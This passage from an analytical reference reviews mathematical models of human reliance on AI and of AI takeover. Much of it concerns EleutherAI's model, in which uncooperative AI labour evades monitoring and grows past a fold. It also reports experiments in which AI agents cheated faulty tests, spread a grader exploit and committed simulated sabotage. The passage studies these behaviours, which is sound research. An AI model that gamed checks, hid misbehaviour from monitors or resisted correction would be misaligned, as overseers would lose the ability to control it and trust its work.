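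The equations lose the human state only at K = 1, so this threshold is not a bifurcation. The researchers attribute the difference to random variation that pushes people across the separatrix. The starting point probably matters at least as much. Every run begins with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 10%, so once K exceeds 0.8 the AI is better than the average person from the first step. In the paper's supplement, the equations without noise keep skill near 1 at every K below 1 when skill starts at 0.95 and delegation at 2%. A population with a different history would therefore have a different threshold.

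The paper estimates K by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. By that measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 were a threshold for society as a whole, AI would have passed it by March 2023. But the researchers acknowledge that exam scores overstate how well a system can do a whole job.

They also tested mandatory practice, in which people must do some tasks without AI. The results at K = 0.9 were:

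| Share of tasks without AI | Skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With a 20% requirement, skill falls from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of about 62%. The paper correctly reports that this requirement preserves 92% more skill than no requirement, but is wrong to say that it saves most of human capability. Only the 40% requirement keeps skill above one half. Unplanned AI failures also preserve skill, which ends at 0.346 when AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never fails.

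The researchers fitted forgetting rates to studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. They say the evidence supports those rates but not the existence of two stable states or a critical threshold. Their largest data test, on school mathematics scores from 15 countries, treats internet use as an outside condition. It therefore leaves out how delegation responds to skill, which produces the two states in the model.

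### How long relearning takes

*The enrichment paradox* also puts the time needed to recover from complete dependence at roughly 1/(αε), and concludes that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. The model's own equation gives a much shorter recovery time.

If people stop using AI altogether, D is zero and the skill equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

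Integrating this from no skill to half skill gives

time = ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

This time is about 4.6/α at ε = 0.01 and about 1.4/α at ε = 0.25. It depends on the logarithm of ε, so making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/α.

| Capacity to relearn from zero (ε) | Time from zero to half skill | Time according to 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4/α | 4/α |
| 0.01 | 4.6/α | 100/α |
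| 0.001 | 6.9/α | 1,000/α |

The estimate 1/(αε) assumes that people keep learning at their initial speed. In the equation, however, only the first small step is slow. Learning then speeds up, because each bit of recovered skill makes the next bit easier to acquire.

The paper reports inconsistent recovery times. Its main text gives 77.8 time units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. The supplement gives about 2,000 units for reaching half skill from zero when α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The formula gives 92 units for those values, and 29 if ε is 0.25 instead. If skill starts at 0.01 rather than zero, the times become 78 and 28, which match the main text almost exactly. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), which is more than twenty times too high.

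The claim about centuries fails for the same reason. Suppose full delegation destroyed 99% of a population's skill in ten years. If people relearned at the same rate as they had forgotten (α = β), they would return to half skill after a little over eight years without AI. For recovery to take two centuries, relearning would have to be more than twenty times slower than forgetting. That is conceivable for a craft whose last teachers have died, but it would need evidence about α that the equation does not provide.

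The dependent state in this model is hard to leave mainly because people keep delegating, and less because relearning is slow. While people are free to use AI, social pressure and AI's better results hold delegation at 100%, so nobody gets the practice that would restore their skill. A temporary ban would have to last until people could match AI. If AI capability is 0.9 and people have regained only half their skill, AI still outperforms them when the ban ends, and delegation may rise again. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people take about 135 time units to reach 0.9, compared with 92 to reach one half.

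### A threshold missing from the equations

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the quality of the data on which AI models train. People who rely on AI think less for themselves, so they write poorer material, which makes worse training data for the next models. With some constants merged, their equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − duM + r₂

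dM/dt = eQ − fuM + r₃

H is human cognitive ability, Q is data quality, M is model capability, and u is the share of thinking that people hand to AI. The r terms stand for outside help such as education and data curation.

For any fixed u, the equations above are linear and have just one balance point, which is stable for every u above zero. They therefore cannot produce the transcritical bifurcation that Wu and colleagues say occurs at a critical value of u, beyond which they say the system settles into a degenerate state. If a equals b and there is no outside help, human ability settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when u is 0.2, 1 when it is 0.5 and 0.25 when it is 0.8. Ability declines smoothly as reliance rises, and recovers along the same path if reliance falls.

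Their simulations show growth, balance and decline, but each under a different set of parameter values. They place the critical value of u where data quality changes fastest, which marks a steep response rather than a fold. If u responded to the other variables, the model might have two stable states, because that response created them in the first two models.

### A reliance trap with a fold

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* models reliance on AI for advice and emotional support as something that spreads from person to person, like an infection. People move from human support to casual AI use, and from there to dependence. The model also includes relational capital, the amount of trusted human support available, which falls when people turn to AI and recovers when they turn to one another. When it is low, more people start using AI and fewer dependent people manage to stop.

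In Wang's model, social pressure drives people to adopt AI. Wang measures this pressure by how many new users each AI user brings in while relationships are still strong, much like the reproduction number of a disease. If this number is below 1, a small amount of AI use dies out, but if it is above 1, the state in which nobody relies on AI is unstable.

A transcritical bifurcation occurs when the number equals 1, and it can be forward or backward. In a *forward* bifurcation, reliance grows gradually from zero as the number rises above 1. In a *backward* bifurcation, the second balance point exists below 1, where it is unstable and marks how large a shock the population can absorb. Wang derives an exact condition for the backward case. In a simplified limit, the bifurcation is backward if the extra adoption pressure caused by weak relationships exceeds the rate at which dependent people stop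 without help.

This condition guarantees only an unstable balance point close to 1. It does not guarantee a stable dependent state further away, so it does not prove that there is a fold. Wang finds the fold numerically, at about 0.69 for one set of parameter values. Between 0.69 and 1, a population with strong relationships can stay free of AI reliance, but one that has suffered a large enough shock stays dependent.

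For those values, when the number passes 1, the population goes from no AI use to 54% dependent and 25% casual users. If social pressure then falls, dependence declines gradually to about 31%, then disappears when the number drops below 0.69, which makes the loop width 31%. Only the return happens at a fold, since the original state disappears at the transcritical point.

Nobody has measured these parameters in a real population. The extra adoption pressure in Wang's example is almost twice the minimum needed for a backward bifurcation with the other values unchanged, so a moderately different population might have no trap. In a simulation of two connected communities, exposure to neighbours' AI use raised the number from 0.85 to 1.13, which made communities vulnerable that would have been safe on their own.

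The human state in this model is also unusually strict because it contains no AI use. A population in which everyone occasionally asked AI for advice would not qualify, even if they had excellent friendships. The model is about whom people turn to for support and has no variable for who makes society's decisions.

### A stock of knowledge that nobody is paid to maintain

The strongest case for a fold comes from economics. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand both how diseases work in general and the particular patient in front of her. Studying the patient's case also teaches her a little about the disease, which adds to her profession's shared knowledge. But she is rewarded for treating the patient, so she doesn't take this wider benefit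 into account.

AI that gives accurate advice about individual patients makes studying each case less worthwhile. Every doctor is better off at first, while the profession's general knowledge slowly goes out of date. The equation for that knowledge is

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + Σ²

X is the precision of general knowledge this year and X′ is its precision next year. E is everyone's total learning effort, c is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² measures how quickly the world changes. The driver is the accuracy of AI's advice, and E falls as that accuracy rises.

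Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to rewards. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in reward. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two stable states are possible only if the elasticity is above 4.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain X with the effort people make when knowledge is already scarce. The effort needed is proportional to X², so halving X cuts it to a quarter. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, because knowing about a patient is of little use to someone who knows nothing about diseases. If the elasticity is 2, halving X halves people's effort, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge shrinks further. If it is 4, effort falls to exactly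 the quarter needed.

At an elasticity of 4, a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Professional training requirements would make effort less elastic, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out for medicine. Below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but gradually, and the knowledge would recover along the same path if AI accuracy fell.

Above 4, a high-knowledge state and a state with no general knowledge can both be stable. As AI becomes more accurate, the high-knowledge state and the unstable point below it converge until they meet at a fold. Beyond the fold, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

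After that, the state with no knowledge is stable at every level of AI accuracy, including zero. Turning the AI off helps only if general knowledge is still above the level people need to rebuild it without AI. Because knowledge takes time to decline, a ban would still work for a period after the fold, much as the small model recovers if its driver overshoots but is quickly reversed. The model has not been fitted to data, so it can't be used to estimate whether that period would last two years or fifty.

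Under the proposed remedy, a regulator first suppresses AI's individual advice until general knowledge has recovered, then allows it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. A summary from the MIT Stone Center says this two-phase policy is necessary in general. But the paper itself drops the first phase if knowledge starts high enough, and the cap has no effect if AI's accuracy is below the best level.

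The best accuracy may be close to the accuracy that causes collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when a very large number of people share their knowledge, the first is a fixed fraction of the second. That fraction is at least 80% for any elasticity above 4, and 91% at an elasticity of 10. A regulator who overestimated the collapse threshold by 25% could therefore cause the collapse while aiming for the best accuracy.

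Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort, with no overlap between generations. Robbins thinks adding older people would change the results about stability. It might, but passing on what they know would not be enough, because in the model all shared knowledge already passes intact to the next generation and erodes because the world changes. Older people would prevent a collapse if they kept learning and teaching even without reward, because some effort would then continue however little general knowledge remained.

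AI could provide a similar constant supply. In one extension, AI systems generate new general knowledge without human help, as they can in fields such as formal mathematics, where software checks the results. Any amount of AI-generated knowledge replaces the zero-knowledge state with one where knowledge is low but positive. In the small model, a large enough reserve also removed the fold. Acemoglu and colleagues do not determine whether enough AI-generated knowledge would remove it in their model.

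### Losing skill and losing control

The five models differ in almost every part of the definition of alternative stable states. The table's return paths for the first three models follow from calculations made for this reference.

| Model | State variables | Driver | As the driver rises | Return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* | One person's skill and delegation | AI skill | The human basin shrinks, with no fold | AI skill must fall at least below the person's remaining skill |
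| *The enrichment paradox* | A population's skill and delegation | AI capability | Transcritical bifurcation at K = 1 | None through lower capability; people must stop delegating |
| Wu and colleagues | Human ability, data quality and model capability | Share of thinking handed to AI | Smooth decline, with no bifurcation | The same path in reverse |
| Wang | Casual use, dependence and relational capital | Social pressure to adopt AI | Backward transcritical bifurcation at 1 | A fold at 0.69, for one set of values |
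| Acemoglu and colleagues | Stock of general knowledge | Accuracy of AI advice | A fold, if the elasticity of effort is above 4 | Suspend AI advice while enough knowledge remains |

In the first two models, people keep doing the work themselves only if they do it better than AI. In *The enrichment paradox*, the human-control state disappears when AI matches full human competence. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, that state survives at any AI skill below 1 (perfect skill), but only because people can reach 1. If human skill could reach only 0.8, the state would disappear when AI skill reached 0.8.

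People still learn chess because they want to play, even though programs have been stronger than every human player for many years. Voters might also want human judges even if AI made fewer mistakes. In the second model, a fixed preference for human work worth 0.1 on the skill scale would move the bifurcation from K = 1 to K = 1.1. If AI continues to improve, this only postpones the change. But a law requiring human judges would hold however good AI became, for as long as people could enforce it.

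Such a law concerns authority, which neither model represents. A patient can refuse an operation she could not perform, and a minister can cancel a computer system he could not have built. Both keep control despite having little skill. People can also keep their skill and lose control. Suppose a town council gives an AI system sole power to make payments, and the town's accountants keep all their skill by doing the books by hand every month. They would count as safe in the first two models, although they could not stop a transfer.

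Authority can also change in a single council vote, while skill changes more slowly. A model of control would therefore need a variable for skill and a separate one, with its own feedbacks, for who has the power to decide.

Skill still matters to control when people need it to use their authority, as with the company that could not practically switch off its payroll system. But knowing when to cancel a system may take a different skill from doing its work. *The enrichment paradox* includes a version of its model in which two skills compete for people's time. If AI takes over only the first, people can spend the time they save on the second, and their overall ability ends up slightly higher than before, but they lose both skills if AI is good at both.

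Suppose the first skill is judging benefit claims and the second is checking an AI system that judges them. Officials could forget how to judge claims and become very good at checking the system, and the public would still have someone able to say that the system was wrong. That would last until a second AI system became better at checking than the officials, and they began to delegate the checking too.

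## What does a model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour show?

The uncooperative share of AI labour is the hardest of the four candidate state variables to measure, but it best captures how much AI systems resist correction. In 2026 David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of how this share might change as AI does more of the work of building AI.

Johnston's post tracks how that share changes over time, starting from today's conditions. It doesn't cover whether the model has a fold or how far conditions would have to improve to undo a takeover, but readers can work out both from the published equations.

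### Two pools of labour

The model covers only labour that goes into building more AI. Work is *uncooperative* if developers would object to it if their audits were good enough to find it, and if it tends to make later systems behave the same way. All other work is cooperative. The model counts tasks rather than systems, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

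Each pool of labour helps produce more of its own kind. People and cooperative AI systems also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*. For example, engineers might reward a system for passing tests and find that it has learned to cheat. Leakage runs only towards the uncooperative pool, because careless work seldom makes a system easier to oversee.

In the model, monitoring and repair reduce the pool of uncooperative AI labour. People and cooperative AI do the monitoring, while uncooperative AI tries to evade it. As the uncooperative share grows, there is less labour to look for problems and more to hide them, so a smaller fraction of misbehaviour is detected, which lets the uncooperative share grow further.

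EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour, which avoids forecasting how fast AI will advance. Time is defined as σ = ln(A/A₀), where A is the amount of AI labour and A₀ is the starting amount. Each doubling adds 0.69 to σ. Faster growth speeds up both pools equally, so a fast and a slow expansion of AI pass through the same states in the same order.

This requires monitoring and repair to speed up along with everything else. If a company always needed six months to agree on a fix, faster growth would leave more problems unfixed, an effect the model could not show.

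### The equations

Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour and p the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour. Leakage is k, and w is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. Repairs intercept a fraction R of uncooperative work. Of what they intercept, they destroy a fraction d and turn the rest into cooperative work. With the same leakage rate for people and AI, as in the central case, the equations are

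G = k(1 − q + p) + wq

F = 1 − q + p + wq − dRG

dq/dσ = 1.75[(1 − R)G/F − q]

G is the uncooperative work produced before any repairs, and F is the total output left after repairs. In the last equation, q moves towards the uncooperative share of new output. The factor 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. EleutherAI bases it on a major model release about every six months.

In the central case there are five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour at the start, q is 5%, k is 0.062, w is 1, d is 0.7 and repairs intercept 28%. Then G is about 0.42, of which 0.30 gets past the repairs. Total output is 5.9, so about 5% of it is uncooperative and the share stays where it is. (This worked example and the next are calculations made for this reference.)

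If people are removed and everything else stays the same, uncooperative work rises to 8% of new output, so q begins to climb. Self-propagation now supplies 46% of uncooperative work, up from 12% when people did most of the building. The model predicts that this larger share will make observed misbehaviour start to curve upwards, even if AI systems are no more careless than people.

Three further quantities determine R, all measured relative to the amount of AI labour. Known problems that nobody has fixed yet are b, fixed problems are s, and e is everything that monitoring misses:

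db/dσ = c(1 − q + p)/F − ρb − b

ds/dσ = ρb − s

de/dσ = c₀ + acq/F − e

Monitoring uncovers problems at a rate set by c, and repair moves them from b to s at rate ρ. Growth itself creates new blind spots at rate c₀, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch. Uncooperative labour creates further blind spots, and the parameter a measures its skill at evasion relative to cooperative labour's skill at monitoring. The final terms −b, −s and −e appear because a fixed stock of monitoring tools or blind spots matters less as AI labour grows.

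The observed fraction of misbehaviour is O = (b + s)/(b + s + e). The intercepted fraction is R = s/(b + s + e), which is smaller because people have to find a problem before they can fix it.

### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI is open about how little evidence there is for some of these values.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% of tasks | Monitoring of OpenAI's systems in use; audits of Google's models |
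| Observed fraction O | 50% | Tests of monitors, which catch 30–90%; detection of cyberattacks |
| Uncooperative share q | 5% | The first figure divided by the second |
| Repair rate ρ | 1.27 | Decline in audit scores across Anthropic's models |
| Leakage k | 0.062 | The assumption that today's share is steady |
| Self-propagation w | 1 | General arguments, with no direct measurement |
| Evasion advantage a | 2 | Judgement |
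| Destroyed fraction d | 0.7 | A rule of thumb about filters and retraining |

The repair rate is one of the better-supported parameters. In five sets of results that Anthropic published with its models, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months, and ρ is the ratio of these two times.

The figure for misbehaviour is less certain. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Google's Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were overeager to reach a goal or play a role. The rate dropped close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed the nudges. EleutherAI still leaves the figure unadjusted because AI models cheat more on difficult problems, which are common in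 AI research.

A bigger difficulty is that hardly any of this misbehaviour reproduces itself today. EleutherAI treats all of it as self-reproducing, as a crude way to allow for a future in which much more of it is. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The most alarming results therefore depend on self-reproducing misbehaviour becoming much more common than it is now.

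The model's starting point may also be out of date. EleutherAI assumes that AI speeds up AI development by 20%, so AI labour is a fifth of human labour. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI accounts for about 38% of current progress there, which would put AI labour at about 0.6 of human labour (calculated for this reference). By the model's measure of time, Anthropic would have covered about 1.6 of the 2.3 doublings between the starting point and parity, where AI and human labour are equal. The low and high ends of METR's estimates would put Anthropic anywhere from just past the starting point to slightly beyond parity.

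### What the model predicts

In the central case, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk, although it says the exact threshold doesn't mean much. The share crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, which is 1.4 years after parity if AI labour keeps doubling every five months. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour.

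On this path, the forces that decide the outcome operate both before and after parity. No trend reverses at parity, so there is no special moment of handover. A company could reach parity with well-behaved AI systems and still lose control in the years that follow.

Half of the sampled futures that end above 20% have crossed that line by the time AI labour is ten times human labour. The fastest quarter cross it within about five months of parity. The smoothness is partly due to EleutherAI's choice to hold leakage and the other rates constant in the model. A sudden jump in leakage produces a sudden failure, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that EleutherAI compares with its model.

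People can observe signs of a smooth failure. If observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But low observed misbehaviour cannot show that a path is good, because every good path in the sample has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

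Monitoring about three times as much would bring the long-run share of uncooperative AI labour below 10%, if everything else stayed the same. Halving AI's leakage would also work. Repair alone would have to be six times as fast, and even extremely fast repair would leave the share at about 8%, because problems must be found before they can be fixed. Improving the behaviour of the current generation wouldn't change the long-run share, since every starting share below takeover that EleutherAI considers leads to the same level.

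The 35% is the share of sampled futures in which uncooperative labour stays below 10%. EleutherAI drew seven uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, so the 35% depends on those ranges as well as on the equations. For example, the central value of self-propagation gives neither pool an advantage, but the sampled range runs from 0.85 to 1.35, and 70% of that range favours the uncooperative pool.

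Letting leakage and self-propagation fluctuate lowers the 35% further, to between 20% and 29% depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. Bad luck has a larger effect than good luck, because a lucky period adds little to safety when the uncooperative share is already low, while an unlucky one can raise that share enough to weaken monitoring.

### Does misbehaviour reproduce itself?

EleutherAI could not find a measurement of self-propagation. Recent experiments show that misbehaviour can spread between AI agents, but they provide less evidence about whether it reaches the next generation.

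In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

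On the first problem, cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted a single cheat, 11% of agents cheated in the next round, and 30% did so three rounds later. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment by Vaid, agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Most of that effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

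In these experiments, misbehaviour spread easily through shared work and mostly died out when the shared work was gone. Self-propagation in EleutherAI's sense needs a longer-lasting channel, such as training a new model on work that automated checks have accepted. The models behind Vaid's agents did not change during the experiments, so the results don't show whether misbehaviour would persist through such a channel.

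In EleutherAI's model, intercepted work can no longer reproduce itself. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated, even though the record labelled nearly all the cheats as rejected. If people leave rejected work where other agents can read it, catching it achieves less than the model assumes.

Other agents can also slow the spread of cheating. In one of Vaid's team experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one honest agent's warning and 2 after two warnings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes both cheating and resistance to it among 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, while about a quarter of the agents began auditing,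 boycotting or complaining.

Susceptibility varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while several other models usually copied the cheat. A single value of w for all AI labour could therefore be misleading, because the most susceptible models might account for most of the spread.

### Where the fold is

The results in the rest of this section, except those credited to EleutherAI, are calculations made for this reference. They assume that AI has grown so much that human labour is negligible (p = 0), that the two pools reproduce equally well (w = 1), and that uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring (a = 2).

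At a balance point, the uncooperative share of new output equals q, so (1 − R)G = qF. Under these assumptions G = k(1 − q) + q and F = 1 − dRG. Substituting both and solving for k gives the leakage that would hold the uncooperative share at q:

k = qR(1 − dq) / {(1 − q)[1 − R(1 − dq)]}

Once the monitoring quantities have settled too, R = fO. Here f = ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.56 is the fraction of known problems that people have fixed, and

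O = (1 − q)/(1 + q + 1.01F)

The 1.01 is c₀/c, which EleutherAI chooses so that monitoring would find half of all misbehaviour if uncooperative labour were very rare. With d = 0.7, the equations give these values:

| Uncooperative share q | Fraction of it observed | Observed misbehaviour, as a share of all AI labour | Leakage that holds q steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 4.3% | 0.032 |
| 25% | 34% | 8.4% | 0.061 |
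| 40% | 25% | 10.1% | 0.076 |
| 55% | 18% | 9.8% | 0.080 |
| 70% | 11% | 7.8% | 0.077 |
| 90% | 3% | 3.1% | 0.065 |
| Close to 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | 0.056 |

The last column rises to 0.080 and then falls, so for leakage between 0.056 and 0.080 the model has two balance points below 100%. At the central value of 0.062, they are at 25% and 93%. The lower one is stable and corresponds to EleutherAI's long-run result. We can call it the *managed state*, since monitoring and repair hold the share there. The upper one is unstable. A third balance point, full takeover at 100%, is stable like the lower one.

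If leakage rises slowly from 0.062, the managed share rises from 25% and the unstable point falls from 93%. They meet at about 55%, at the fold, when leakage reaches 0.080. If leakage goes any higher, the share rises towards 100% from any starting point.

Someone who tracked only observed misbehaviour might miss the approach to the fold. While the true share more than doubles, from 25% to 55%, observed misbehaviour goes only from 8.4% to 9.8%, and it peaks and begins to fall before the fold. It is a much better guide at low shares, where it roughly doubles as the true share rises from 10% to 25%.

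To find the return point, consider a tiny cooperative pool that survives a takeover. Relative to its size, it loses k through leakage and gains (1 − d)f/3.01 from uncooperative work that repairs convert. The pool can grow only if k is below

0.3 × 0.56/3.01 = 0.056

Leakage has to drop from 0.080 to 0.056, a loop width of 30%, before full takeover loses stability in a transcritical bifurcation. The share can then fall back to a managed level of about 21%.

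### Which side of the fold?

The central estimate of leakage, 0.062, is in the bistable range, 0.018 below the fold. EleutherAI estimates that leakage today is between 0.062 and 0.083, and the top of that range is past the fold.

But the top figure doesn't seem to follow from the post's method. With the central values, the published calibration formula gives 0.061 if the true rate of misbehaviour is flat. It gives 0.052 if misbehaviour is falling at 22% per unit of σ, the steepest decline in EleutherAI's main range. At 0.052, full takeover isn't stable, and the only stable state is the managed one, at about 19%. Today's leakage could therefore be below, inside or above the bistable range, depending on which figure one uses.

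Small changes in other quantities also move the fold. If uncooperative work reproduced just 4% better than cooperative work, the managed state would disappear at the central leakage. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated guide to the model, also describes small changes that tip the central case into takeover. If uncooperative labour were five times as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, the fold would drop to 0.048, and the managed state would again disappear at the central leakage.

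More monitoring moves the fold in the other direction. Tripling monitoring brings the share just below 10%, as EleutherAI found, and moves the fold from 0.080 to about 0.20, so leakage could then triple without removing the managed state.

The bistable range, from 0.056 to 0.080, is narrow compared with the uncertainty about leakage. EleutherAI's sampling puts AI's leakage between 0.006 and 0.95, with about 51% of the draws below the bistable range, 41% above it and 8% inside it. If the other quantities have their central values, the outcome depends much more on whether leakage is above or below the range than on society's history.

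### Why destroying bad work makes recovery harder

The width of the loop depends heavily on d, the fraction of intercepted work that repairs destroy rather than redirect. An output filter that blocks a suspicious action destroys the work. Retraining a misbehaving model is closer to redirecting the work, because the same labour then does something useful. EleutherAI set d to 0.7 because developers heavily filter the output of their leading models in real time, and describes d as the quantity with the weakest evidence.

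| Destroyed fraction d | Managed share at leakage of 0.062 | Managed state disappears at leakage of | Full takeover loses stability below | Loop width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.186, without a jump | 0.186 | none |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.099 | 0.093 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.080 | 0.056 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.067 | 0.019 | 72% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.062 | 0 | 100% |

If repairs redirect everything they intercept, there is no fold. The equation for balance reduces to

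k = fq/[2 − f + (1 + f)q]

which rises steadily with q. The uncooperative share then reaches 100% gradually as leakage approaches 0.186, and comes back down the same path if leakage falls. A fold appears only when d exceeds about 0.34.

If repairs destroy everything they intercept, lowering leakage cannot bring the managed state back, because a small cooperative pool would have no converted work to rebuild it and would shrink as long as there was any leakage. The fold also moves down to about 0.0624, less than 1% above the central estimate.

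EleutherAI reports that its results depend only weakly on d. That is a fair description of the forecast, since the central case ends above 10% in every row, but it would be wrong for any question about recovery, because the loop width ranges from zero to 100% over the same values of d.

In the model, the difference between filtering and retraining matters most after a takeover, when only redirected work can make the cooperative share grow. It might look minor to a developer while most AI labour is cooperative. But a constant d is hard to believe after a takeover, because retraining turns bad work into good only if someone trustworthy does it, and the remaining cooperative labour might struggle to do it at all.

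### A takeover too slow to finish

In this model, the uncooperative share can rise slowly rather than suddenly once leakage passes the fold. With leakage at 0.083, just beyond the fold, the share would take nearly 200 doublings of AI labour to go from 25% to 75%. At five months per doubling, that is about 80 years. The change is also physically impossible, since it would require AI labour to grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. At a leakage of 0.12, the same change takes about 22 doublings, or nine years.

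The same caution applies to EleutherAI's long-run levels. EleutherAI sorts sampled futures by the uncooperative share at σ = 220, when AI labour has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵. In the central case, the share crosses 10% within a plausible amount of growth, but it might never get near 25%. A policymaker should probably pay more attention to the share after AI labour has doubled five or ten times than to its eventual level.

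Recovery is slow for the same reason. Suppose a takeover left 1% of AI labour cooperative, and developers then somehow ended leakage entirely. With d at 0.7, the cooperative share would take roughly 35 doublings to reach 10%, or about 15 years at the same pace. The model measures time in doublings, so it cannot represent a pause in AI growth during which people rebuild oversight.

### Where the model stops being reliable

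EleutherAI warns that the model works only while cooperative labour far outweighs uncooperative labour. The fold is at an uncooperative share of 55% and the return path begins near 100%, so both are well outside that range. The loop width of 30% is a property of the equations and can't be used as a real-world estimate.

The model leaves out some effects that would make a takeover easier and harder to reverse. A large uncooperative pool might sabotage cooperative work directly, whereas in the model it only hides. The cooperative pool might also run out of capacity to make repairs. Both effects would grow with the uncooperative share, so less leakage would be enough to hold q steady, especially when q is high. That would move the fold to a lower leakage and probably widen the loop.

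Public and corporate reactions would work in the opposite direction. The model assumes that nobody changes policy, however much misbehaviour they see. But a company that found misbehaviour in 8% of its AI labour would probably move staff and computing power from building AI to monitoring it, as OpenAI did on a smaller scale when it shut down its training service in July 2026. If monitoring effort rose steeply enough with observed misbehaviour, the fold might vanish or move so far that the system never reached it. However, the observed figure stops rising once the true share reaches about 40%, so a response that depended on it would weaken as the danger grew.

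The model also has no lasting reserve like the one that removed the fold in the small model of delegation. Human labour could be such a reserve, since people keep producing cooperative work and monitoring even after every AI system has become uncooperative. But EleutherAI holds the amount of human labour fixed while AI labour grows without limit, so the effect of human labour shrinks towards zero. A company could keep a reserve by adding human auditors in proportion to its AI labour, but the cost would rise rapidly.

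Full takeover in this model is also not quite the same as AI control, because the uncooperative share describes who builds AI and how, not who owns the data centres or can cut off their power. People might still be able to shut down a wholly uncooperative AI industry, at great expense, and start again from older models. Human control is also hardly secure in a managed state where a quarter of AI labour resists correction, even if that state is stable.

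## How far would conditions have to be reversed to restore human control?

In one version of the small model of delegation, a 3% fall in the driver would restore human control after a takeover, while in another no fall would be enough. Published models differ just as widely, including two from 2026 that track how people lose and rebuild the ability to work without AI.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person works either with or without AI and tends to copy people who are doing better. The value of a person's work without AI equals their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. The value of their work with AI is a benefit b that is the same for everyone. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use.

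Experts start switching to AI when b rises above 1. Returning is harder because someone who gives up AI after long use starts with almost no skill and has to become good enough to attract imitators before going back to AI. With Lambiotte's default values, this happens only if b is below 0.32, so the loop width is 68%.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, tracks adaptive capacity, people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which they maintain by exploring and experimenting for themselves. Each hour of exploration adds more capacity when people already have more of it. In Battu's main example, the high-capacity state disappears at a fold when AI use reaches 58% of its maximum. The low-capacity state is still stable at zero AI use, so ending AI use would not by itself restore the lost capacity.

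The table compares these results with the widths from earlier sections. (The widths, and the worked numbers in the rest of this section, are calculations made for this reference unless the text credits a named work.)

| Model | Driver | Loop width | Main influence on the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model of delegation | Handing over relative to taking back (c/r) | 3%, 31%, 76% or no return | Reserve of 3%, 1%, 0.1% or none |
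| Small model, with pressure that grows with AI's share | The outside part of the pressure | 57% | Reserve of 1%, and the strength of that feedback |
| Lambiotte | Benefit of AI-assisted work | 28% to 68% | Speed of relearning, and how often people try the other way of working |
| Wang | Social pressure to adopt AI | 31% | One set of parameter values |
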